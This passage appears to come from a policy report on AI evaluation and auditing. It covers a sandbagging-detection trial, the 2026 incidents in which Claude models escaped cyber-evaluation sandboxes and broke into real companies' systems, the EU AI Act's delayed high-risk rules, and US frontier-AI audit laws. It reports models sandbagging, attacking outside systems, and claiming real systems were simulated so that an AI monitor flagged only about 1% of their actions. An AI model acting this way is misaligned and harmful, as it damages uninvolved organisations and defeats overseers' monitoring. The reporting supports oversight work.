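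The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagging model's full performance. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model was sandbagging. The technique is still useful for measuring a model's capability, because it brings out the ability whatever the reason for the earlier low score. But developers seldom give assessors permission to retrain their models.

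The blue team had done better in an easier practice game, in which the red team made only a token effort. The blue team's methods mostly worked, although it missed one sandbagger. Stopping there would have meant validating the methods on specimens that were too easy, a mistake the Department of Defense warns against.

Two flawed models are far too few to estimate a detection rate. Even if the blue team had caught both without error, the result would have shown only that its detection rate was at least 22%, with 95% confidence. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't give statistical guarantees. They also note that real sandbagging might be easier to find, because a model might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, or harder, because it might resist retraining.

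### Evaluations that broke into real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The news prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

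In each case, the model had to find a piece of secret information in a fictional company's network. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, had left the connection open. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic could reach only two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

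In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. AISI had also reported an incident of its own, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In that case, the testers had given it internet access on purpose.

The features that made these evaluations informative also made them dangerous. Testers switch off a model's cyber safeguards to see what it can do, set it a problem that rewards persistence, and repeat the exercise thousands of times. The NRC's cold starts also caused wear on the diesels because they imitated a real emergency. That wear mainly affected the engines' owners, while the AI evaluations harmed organisations that had no part in the test.

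The incidents also revealed more severe misconduct than planned tests had. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had described the real systems as part of a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, after researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe.

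### The halt and what changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble. It soon restarted the internal ones. By 31 August it had also resumed external evaluations of unreleased models, after a halt of at most 39 days. Anthropic separately paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI had also paused some work on its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

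During the halt, Anthropic moved its riskiest internal tests to better-isolated computers. It also built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the test and alerts a person. Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run the test without internet access by default, and check the isolation before every evaluation.
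- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for one elsewhere.
- Tell the model which systems it may and may not touch.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

This was a real but short deferral of testing. Anthropic uses cyber evaluations to decide what safeguards a new model needs before release, so it had a commercial reason to resume them. But no regulator set conditions or a final deadline for resuming. Anthropic wrote the new rules and decided when testing could restart.

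The changes made testing safer for outsiders but not more accurate. An isolated test with clear boundaries may even be less realistic, and Anthropic acknowledges that testers have to weigh the realism that internet access adds against its risks.

Anthropic also checked its monitors against the three incidents it had first disclosed. The new blocking monitors caught them reliably, but the engineers already knew what kind of behaviour to look for, so the test was not blind. A separate monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, itself an AI model, treated this as true. When researchers removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

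### False reassurance

Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 shows how a weak test can mislead a developer. The company trained one version with exercises that rewarded it for giving up when a task was impossible within the rules, and one without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on tests of its tendencies, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it more useful. The company now thinks removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misconduct.

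A difference that could be due to chance may still be real. Suppose one version of a model misbehaves in 10% of test runs and another in 15%. In 60 runs of each, the expected counts are six and nine, and chance alone often produces a gap of three. A developer who takes that result to mean the versions are equally safe could release the one that misbehaves 50% more often.

Tests can also cover the wrong situation. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face and ran eight of its models through it. None attacked. Researchers had also trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit faulty tasks, to study how such cheating affects a model's other behaviour. That version attacked in 38% of runs. Anthropic takes this as a sign that frequent cheating during training might make such attacks more likely. The result also means that the simulation can bring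 out the behaviour in at least one model. However, Mythos 5, one of the eight models that did not attack, had already broken into a real company. In a different simulation based on that incident, it took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30% of runs of that second simulation. They acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. The testers therefore can't tell whether the models would do the same to a real system, and testing that on a real system would be reckless.

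### Access, leaks and the supply of assessors

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Assessors also depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model, which gives them a reason to soften criticism even if nobody asks them to.

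METR has much wider access for its investigation of the Anthropic incidents. The agreement covers records from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and Anthropic says METR can have as much time as it needs. This is closer to the access that Brundage and colleagues describe for AAL-2, although Anthropic granted it voluntarily and after the harm had occurred.

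Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Leaked weights could give criminals or a foreign government a powerful model, and an assessor who works for several companies might carry secrets between them. Assessors also need to protect their private test questions. If a developer trains its next model on those questions, the model may score well without having the ability or restraint that the test is meant to measure. Developers often refuse to promise not to do this.

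Assessors can reduce the first risk by working on monitored computers at the developer's offices, or dividing the work so that no one person sees everything. Engineers have also built secure computing environments that keep each side's secrets from the other. Anthropic and AISI have tried one, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Skilled people are scarce as well. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide assess frontier AI safety full-time. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and AISI had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Money is probably a smaller problem than staffing at the lower levels, since AAL-2 audits of ten developers at $1 million each would cost $10 million, a fraction of AISI's budget. Brundage and colleagues think assessors could probably cover most frontier developers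 at the lower levels by recruiting from related fields, but could not immediately meet a general demand for audits at the highest levels.

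## The European Union's delay of its high-risk AI rules

The European Union has postponed its duties for "high-risk" AI systems, mainly because the technical standards for meeting them were not ready, but also because there were too few assessors. Under the AI Act, in force since August 2024, these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, a new law postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. They concern particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or running part of a medical device. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, including frontier models, began in August 2025, and the delay did not change them.

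### What the Act requires

An AI system can be high-risk because of its purpose or because of the product it is part of. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* lists the eight areas of use in the Act's Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice. Annex I covers products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. AI that is a safety component of such a product, or is itself such a product, is high-risk if EU product law requires an outside assessment.

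The company that develops the system, which the Act calls the provider, has most of the duties. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists the main ones: managing risks, checking the quality of data, documenting the system, keeping automatic logs, informing users, allowing human oversight, and making the system accurate, robust and secure. For example, the provider of a CV-screening tool would have to check its training data for bias and make sure a recruiter could overrule the tool. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

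The Act does not specify how accurate a system must be. EU product laws usually state such requirements in general terms and leave the details to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies (CEN and CENELEC, for AI) write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

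Companies can comply without using harmonised standards. But a company that devises its own method risks the authorities later deciding that the method is inadequate, much as American carmakers feared that a car would pass a crash test with their dummy and fail with the government's. A standard mainly reduces this legal risk. It can be listed in the Official Journal without anyone showing, on systems with known faults, that it leads companies to find those faults. ASME's 1970 rules for inspecting reactors had the same weakness.

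### Who checks the systems

The Act requires much less independent checking than the term "high-risk" suggests.

| System | Who assesses it | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote identification or emotion recognition | An outside body, or the provider if it has fully applied harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| The other seven Annex III areas, such as hiring and credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
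| AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices | Whoever the product law specifies | 2 August 2028 |

National authorities approve the outside assessors, which are called notified bodies. Under Article 43 of the Act, a biometrics company must use one if there are no harmonised standards and no Commission substitute for them. Keeping the original date without standards would therefore have meant more outside assessment of biometric systems, if enough notified bodies were available.

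The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed the rules, confirms that adding high-risk AI to a product does not automatically mean a notified body must assess it. If the product law lets a manufacturer assess its own product using harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the AI still counts as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines and must meet the Act's other requirements.

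For hiring and credit systems, the EU postponed the legal duties and the companies' own assessments, not an independent audit. The delay is therefore a more useful precedent for timing legal duties than for deciding whether outside auditors should wait for better methods.

### From a readiness trigger to fixed dates

By late 2025 the standards were well behind schedule. CEN-CENELEC was due to release a draft of its logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, for comment in February 2025 and a draft of its cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, in August. It released both in May 2026. Many national governments had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act and approve notified bodies. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* notes that the Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidance on which systems are high-risk.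 The Commission published a draft in May.

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a readiness trigger for the high-risk duties. Once the Commission had formally decided that companies had enough support, which could be harmonised standards, its own specifications or its guidelines, Annex III systems would have six months to comply and AI in products would have twelve. Without a decision in time, the duties would begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. A decision on 2 October 2026, for example, would have started the Annex III duties on 2 April 2027, eight months before that long-stop date.

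The Commission estimated that its changes to the Act, including the delay, would save between €297 million and €433 million in total. It did not carry out a formal impact assessment because, it said, there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. That was a poor reason, because Parliament soon chose a different option.

The European Parliament's position of 26 March, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), removed the trigger and turned the two long-stop dates into fixed starting dates. Parliament also told the Commission to have the support ready in time, citing legal certainty and the need to avoid further delays. The Council, which represents national governments, accepted fixed dates in the final agreement. According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, both institutions adopted the text in June. It entered into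 force on 27 July 2026.

Parliament also wanted to move every product law on the Annex I list into a category where sectoral rules come first and most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The final law did this only for machinery. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, and those requirements must apply by August 2028.

The delay gives Annex III systems 16 months more than the original timetable and AI in products 12 months more. Parliament kept the Commission's latest possible start dates, so companies no longer face an earlier start.

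### How the two designs change incentives

Under a readiness trigger, a company can lose money when a standard is finished. In an invented example, a company saves €100,000 for every month without the duties, and a standard would cut its compliance costs by €500,000. If finishing the standard starts the duties eight months sooner, the company gives up €800,000 to save €500,000. It therefore has a reason to want the standard late, and if its staff sit on the drafting committee, they can delay it by raising objections. Under a fixed date, the same company saves €500,000 if the standard is ready and loses nothing by helping to finish it.

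The Commission's version limited this problem in two ways. Its long-stop dates capped what anyone could gain by stalling, and the Commission could have declared companies ready based on its own guidelines, whatever the committee did. But this gave the Commission control over both the preparations and the timetable, as EPA had when its chemical screening programme stalled.

The trigger also made planning difficult. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called the start date a "moving target", and SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that the uncertain timing could make the rules more complex. A company might have had only six months' notice to document a system and set up risk management, so a cautious company would have had to start without knowing the date.

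A fixed date puts pressure on the standards bodies to finish, but it can also lead them to skip steps. In October 2025, before the Commission proposed the delay, they agreed to publish key standards without a formal vote if the earlier round of comments and voting, called the enquiry, went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "an exceptional and temporary measure". The standards bodies would not address comments from the enquiry until the next version, so a standard could come into use with faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

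A fixed date motivates companies to prepare only if they expect it to be kept. Lawmakers postponed the previous fixed date, August 2026, less than a week before it arrived, and a company that expects another postponement has little reason to spend money on compliance or standards. The new law's instruction that the Commission have the supporting measures ready "in due time" appears only in the preamble, and the law sets no penalty if the Commission fails. A fixed date is still harder to extend than a trigger, because Parliament and the Council have to pass another law in public, whereas a trigger is delayed whenever the Commission does nothing.

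### Arguments about the delay

The business argument for delay was that companies could not prepare properly for rules that lacked details. The Commission reported that its consultations had revealed a lack of standards, guidance and assessors, which would raise costs and slow innovation. The argument is strongest for small firms, since large companies can pay lawyers and engineers to interpret terms such as "accurate". It is weaker for duties that are clear without a standard, such as keeping technical documentation or naming the person responsible for handling complaints.

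EVS, the Estonian standards organisation, reports CEN-CENELEC's view that harmonised standards create legal certainty and help turn regulation into engineering practice. These benefits are a good reason to finish the standards, but they do not show that every duty has to wait for them.

Critics outside industry have questioned how the standards are made. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, a complainant preparing a report on the process asked the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and about the mix of experts on the AI committee. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards are developed. The complaint was not about the delay, but it matters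 to the choice between a trigger and a date, because outsiders cannot tell a real technical difficulty from stalling if they cannot see who is holding up a standard.

The best argument against the delay is that for many systems it lasts longer than 16 months. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The new law clarifies that a company that has lawfully sold one unit by then can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but systems for private employers have no such deadline.

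AI products change often, so many will probably lose the exemption. But the risk of losing it gives providers a reason to delay significant changes, or to describe them as minor, even when the changes would make a system safer.

### Protection in the meantime

Much of the Act applies during the delay. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that the new law did not suspend the existing bans on certain AI practices or the duties for general-purpose models. Most of the Act's transparency duties began on 2 August 2026, but generative AI systems already on the market have until 2 December to start marking their output. From that date, the Act will also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, with limits on when a provider is responsible for misuse.

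These rules address different harms from those covered by the postponed rules, so they do little in the meantime for someone rejected by a biased CV screener. That person can still rely on discrimination and data protection law, but may struggle to prove a case without the logs and documentation that the Act would have required. People who use AI-equipped medical devices are better protected because the existing device rules, including any outside assessment, still apply.

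Lawmakers sequenced the duties by type of system. They could instead have started with the duties that depended least on standards, such as documentation and record-keeping, and postponed the harder ones on accuracy and robustness. Companies would then have set up their compliance work in stages and perhaps redone some of it, but the authorities and the people writing the remaining standards would have had records more than a year sooner.

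### Standards and assessors in late 2026

The quality management standard, which covers how a provider organises its compliance work, was the first of the main standards to be ready. When the draft went out for comment in October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* gave a planned publication date of 31 January 2027. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the finished version under 4 August 2026, almost six months ahead of plan, so the faster procedure seems to have helped. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the Commission then cited the standard in the Official Journal and that it became applicable on 14 October.

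| Standard | Draft due | Draft sent for comment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | September 2025 | October 2025 | August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | August 2025 | May 2026 | Planned for January 2027 |
| Logging | February 2025 | May 2026 | Planned for May 2027 |

The risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also went out for comment in May 2026. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published documents from the AI committee and 35 still in development, though not all of these support the Act.

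The new law lets notified bodies that already work under certain product laws assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin, so these bodies will need approval under the AI Act itself to handle work that arrives around the deadline.

The logging standard will leave companies little time to prepare even if it is published on time. The quality management standard became applicable about ten weeks after its listed publication date. At the same pace, a logging standard published on 30 May 2027 would become applicable in early August, less than four months before the Annex III duties begin. Under the Commission's original proposal, the Commission could have started those duties early only by declaring companies ready before 2 June 2027. If it had waited for the logging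 standard to become applicable, it would have missed that date, and the duties would have begun on 2 December 2027 anyway.

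## Audit laws and proposals for frontier AI in the United States

American lawmakers are deciding when outside auditors should examine frontier AI developers, whereas the EU mainly postponed companies' assessments of their own systems. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. California is setting criteria for auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. OpenAI has proposed making evaluation mandatory only once the federal government can carry it out. Congress had passed no audit law by late October 2026, when Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* said auditors would "eventually" check compliance with federal law.

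### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. The law firm Hunton calls it the first American law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. The bill had support from both parties, AI safety advocates and some of the industry.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* places its heaviest duties on each "large frontier developer". A company qualifies if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and other later training, and if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to National Law Review, the law will probably cover only a handful of companies today.

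From 1 January 2027, these companies must send the state's emergency management agency a yearly disclosure statement listing their owners, addresses and contacts. They also pay a share of the agency's costs. From 1 January 2028, they must publish a safety framework and follow it. The audit duty begins that same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company protects its model weights and how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. But each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.

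The auditor must perform an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", which contains the rules on frameworks, public reports about new models and truthful statements. The duty is therefore a compliance audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also calls it. Suppose a company promises in its framework to give outside experts two weeks to try to get past a model's safeguards before each release. The auditor can check in contracts and logs whether the experts had two weeks, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether two weeks is long enough. The company could cut the period to two days, publish its reasons within 30 days, and pass the next audit.

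Some provisions bring the auditor closer to judging adequacy. The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The same section of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company claims that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, an auditor may need to examine the evidence for that claim. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that honestly relied on a weak test would probably not violate it.

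### How the Illinois auditor works

Auditors must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The Act does not define the phrase or name a body that sets the standards. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are professional rules on matters such as independence, planning and evidence. Such rules can help an auditor sample release decisions and document the findings, but they do not cover how to test a model for hidden behaviour. Critics doubt that suitable standards exist for frontier AI, though this matters less for a compliance audit because most of the criteria come from the company's own framework.

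The audit firm must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. Neither the firm nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer still selects and pays the auditor. It must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect its secrets, it can require auditors to read documents on its premises and restrict copying or note-taking, which could make it harder for them to support their conclusions later.

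The report goes first to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must also send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the state's Attorney General. The Act provides only for a redacted copy to go to the state, even when officials ask for access, although National Law Review's summary describes the state as receiving the full report. Another provision exempts unredacted reports the state holds from freedom of information requests, so the legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

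A company that fails to have an audit, or breaks its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A first penalty could cost no more than an AAL-2 audit, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate. A large developer would probably worry more about the publicity, or about what a court might infer from a missing audit if an accident happened.

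The Act sets no date for finishing the first audit, so a company could hire its auditor late in 2028 and publish the findings in 2029. The emergency management agency must publish its first report on frontier AI safety, with any recommended changes to the law, by 1 January 2029, and may have to write it before seeing many audits.

### Protection in Illinois before 2028

Latham & Watkins date the law's general start to 1 January 2027. The text gives no later date for several other duties, which should therefore begin then:

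- Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months.
- Developers may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers or violations.

National Law Review says the incident reports and the whistleblower protections both start in 2028. If that is right, Illinois residents will have much less protection during the first year, when large developers' main new duty would be to identify themselves and pay a fee.

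The incident rule is also narrow. For example, it covers theft of model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Nobody was reported hurt in the 2026 break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity evaluations, so the break-ins might not have qualified unless they met the Act's test for deceptive models. A company could follow the interim rules without reporting an event that an auditor would want to examine.

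### California's auditors without an audit duty

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that lawmakers who act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check and later lawmakers can use. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI.

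Two laws completed on 9 September 2026 are a step in that direction. The first (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) by 1 January 2028. An IVO is an auditor that the agency has recognised as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. Before setting the criteria, the agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

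The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. If the agency waits until that day to open the register, auditors will have no chance to register before the ban begins.

Neither law creates a general duty to be audited. SB 813 expressly does not require a developer to "engage an IVO or to undergo a covered AI audit". Its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, called it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, a 2025 analysis of an earlier version of that bill, the state wanted a register without such a duty so that it could identify reliable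 auditors "should such auditing be required by law in the future". That requirement would take another law, because no date or finished standard will trigger it.

### What California's lawmakers removed

Earlier versions of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification. At first, a developer sued for harm caused by its model could have used a certificate as an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the claimant proves the basic facts. A later version only presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and let the claimant challenge this with evidence. In the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit.

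This change makes audits less attractive to developers but avoids giving companies legal protection based on unproven tests. Even if a certifier's methods missed half of all dangerous flaws, the original bill would have helped companies defend themselves against people harmed by the missed flaws. The final version lets a court consider how good the audit was.

The legislature also narrowed what SB 813 means by an audit. Under an earlier version, auditors would have checked whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security, whereas under the final version they check the internal controls, processes and systems a company needs to comply with state law. This moves California closer to Illinois's compliance audit, although an IVO may also assess a model's risks directly and need not do compliance audits.

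The criteria for IVOs must cover expertise, methods, conflicts of interest and independence. Applicants name the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, but the law does not require them to show how often those methods find a real flaw. The agency could add a blind trial, as ASME did for weld inspectors, in which applicants look for flaws planted in AI models. The agency's 2028 deadline leaves little time to build realistic test models, and if the trial were too easy, weak auditors would receive an official endorsement.

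The final version of AB 1405 also starts later and is apparently less strict than an earlier version, which would have begun enrolling auditors in January 2027, two years sooner. The earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The digest of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit and a general rule against interests that would impair independence. An auditor hoping to join a developer might therefore be lenient and apply for a job after finishing the report.

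### New York and Virginia

New York lawmakers considered an independent audit requirement before Illinois adopted one. They included it in an earlier version of the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, but later dropped it. The governor signed the law in December 2025, and National Law Review dates its amendments to 27 March 2026. Latham & Watkins confirms that neither New York nor California has an equivalent of the Illinois audit requirement. When the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, New York will rely on developers' safety and transparency duties without an auditor to check compliance.

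Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directed the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend legislation. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advises lawmakers on auditing, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned. Such a law would not necessarily require developers to hire licensed auditors.

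A study costs little and could help Virginia avoid mistakes made elsewhere. It can also become a reason to wait for further study. Virginia could reduce this risk by using the first Illinois audits as evidence, but it would probably have to wait until 2029 to do so.

### Bills in Congress

The strongest audit proposal is in the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released on 4 June 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the draft as a text for public comment before the bill is formally introduced.

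Under the draft, large frontier developers would have to hire IVOs licensed by the director of CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the IVOs would check compliance and judge whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate for "achieving acceptable levels of mitigation of catastrophic risks". They would do this twice a year and whenever the director asked, and would report to the director.

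| Question | Illinois | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| What does the auditor judge? | Compliance | Compliance and adequacy |
| How often? | Once a year | Twice a year, and on request |
| Who approves auditors? | Nobody, but they must be competent and independent | CAISI |
| What does the government receive? | A redacted report | A report to CAISI's director |

The draft's adequacy audits require someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the bill would define. A vague definition would leave each auditor to set the standard, and two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same company. Even with a clear definition, auditors would need evidence that the company's safeguards met it, and much of that evidence would come from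 poorly validated model tests.

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the bill is based on one part of the draft and would require independent audits and transparency reports. According to National Law Review, its duties would vary with the developer's size, and it would create a uniform national standard. Congress can vote on the bill, unlike the draft, but it still has to pass both chambers and get the president's signature.

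The draft Great American AI Act includes a three-year limit on state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If Congress passed such a limit in 2027 and it covered audits, it could cancel the audits Illinois has already ordered before the first one takes place. Federal audits could not replace them until CAISI had licensed enough auditors, and developers might not need any audit in the meantime.

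To avoid duplicate work, Illinois lets a developer satisfy the state law by following designated federal rules, but only if those rules require audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. That condition would prevent a gap in audit requirements as long as Congress left the states free to apply it.

### Proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic

In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation that would make evaluation mandatory once CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. Evaluators would then have a deadline for each model. If they missed it, the developer could deploy the model.

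The blueprint addresses CAISI's limited capacity in two ways. Evaluation becomes mandatory only once CAISI can administer it, and a deadline then keeps a backlog from blocking releases. For example, if CAISI could evaluate ten models a year on time and developers submitted fifteen, five could be released without a completed evaluation despite the mandate. Critics have objected to this arrangement, but the deadline would also give CAISI a reason to focus on the most dangerous models.

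The condition for starting the duty would resemble the readiness trigger that the European Parliament removed from the AI Act, and would give developers a similar reason not to help CAISI get ready. CAISI's capacity would also depend partly on funding from Congress.

Anthropic's proposal from the same month would let test results block a model's release. This gives an evaluator more power than an Illinois auditor, who can report a violation but cannot stop a deployment. It also makes errors more harmful, because a false alarm could keep a sound model off the market and a missed flaw could let a dangerous one through with the government's approval. The methods that failed in the sandbagging trial would be a poor basis for blocking releases. A demonstration that a model can carry out a dangerous task would be a much better one.

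Neither company's plan had become law by late 2026. Both companies would be subject to the rules they proposed, and both know things about the technology that legislators don't. Their proposals are useful for working out what a law could require, but lawmakers should expect each company to favour terms it can accept.

### The White House accord and voluntary pledges

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

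The accord could lead to outside audits before Illinois starts requiring them, because companies can hire an auditor without waiting for a law or a federal licence. But a company that chose a lenient auditor, or stopped taking part, would face no legal penalty. A developer also could not use the accord to avoid the Illinois audit, since the state accepts a federal substitute only if it requires independent audits.

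Anthropic had gone further in one respect on 12 September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Among other steps, he called for developers to embed outside evaluators in their companies, and Anthropic committed to do so unilaterally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then pledged to match the commitment, according to an ANI report that month.

An embedded evaluator could watch a release decision being made and ask for another test before it was final, while an annual auditor would have to reconstruct the decision from records, perhaps months later. But an evaluator who works inside a company every day may come to see problems as its staff do, and depends on the company for continued access. California's planned criteria for IVOs could help by setting independence rules that voluntary evaluators could also follow.

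### The schemes compared

The table shows each scheme's position in late 2026. For the voluntary schemes, the deferred step is a duty that somebody can enforce.

| Scheme | First step | Deferred step | What ends the deferral | Protection meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Disclosure statements from January 2027 | Safety frameworks and annual compliance audits | A fixed date, 1 January 2028 | Incident reports and whistleblower protection, probably from 2027 |
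| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (laws) | Criteria for IVOs by January 2028, auditor register by January 2029 | Any general duty to be audited | Another state law | Published frameworks under SB 53 |
| New York RAISE Act (law) | Safety and transparency duties from January 2027 | Independent audits, dropped from the bill | Another state law | The RAISE Act's other duties |
| Virginia HB 797 (law) | A study | Licensing of auditors | Another state law, possibly in 2027 | None under HB 797 |
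| Great American AI Act (draft) | Licensing of auditors by CAISI | Compliance and adequacy audits twice a year | Passage by Congress, then enough licensed auditors | State laws, unless Congress limits them |
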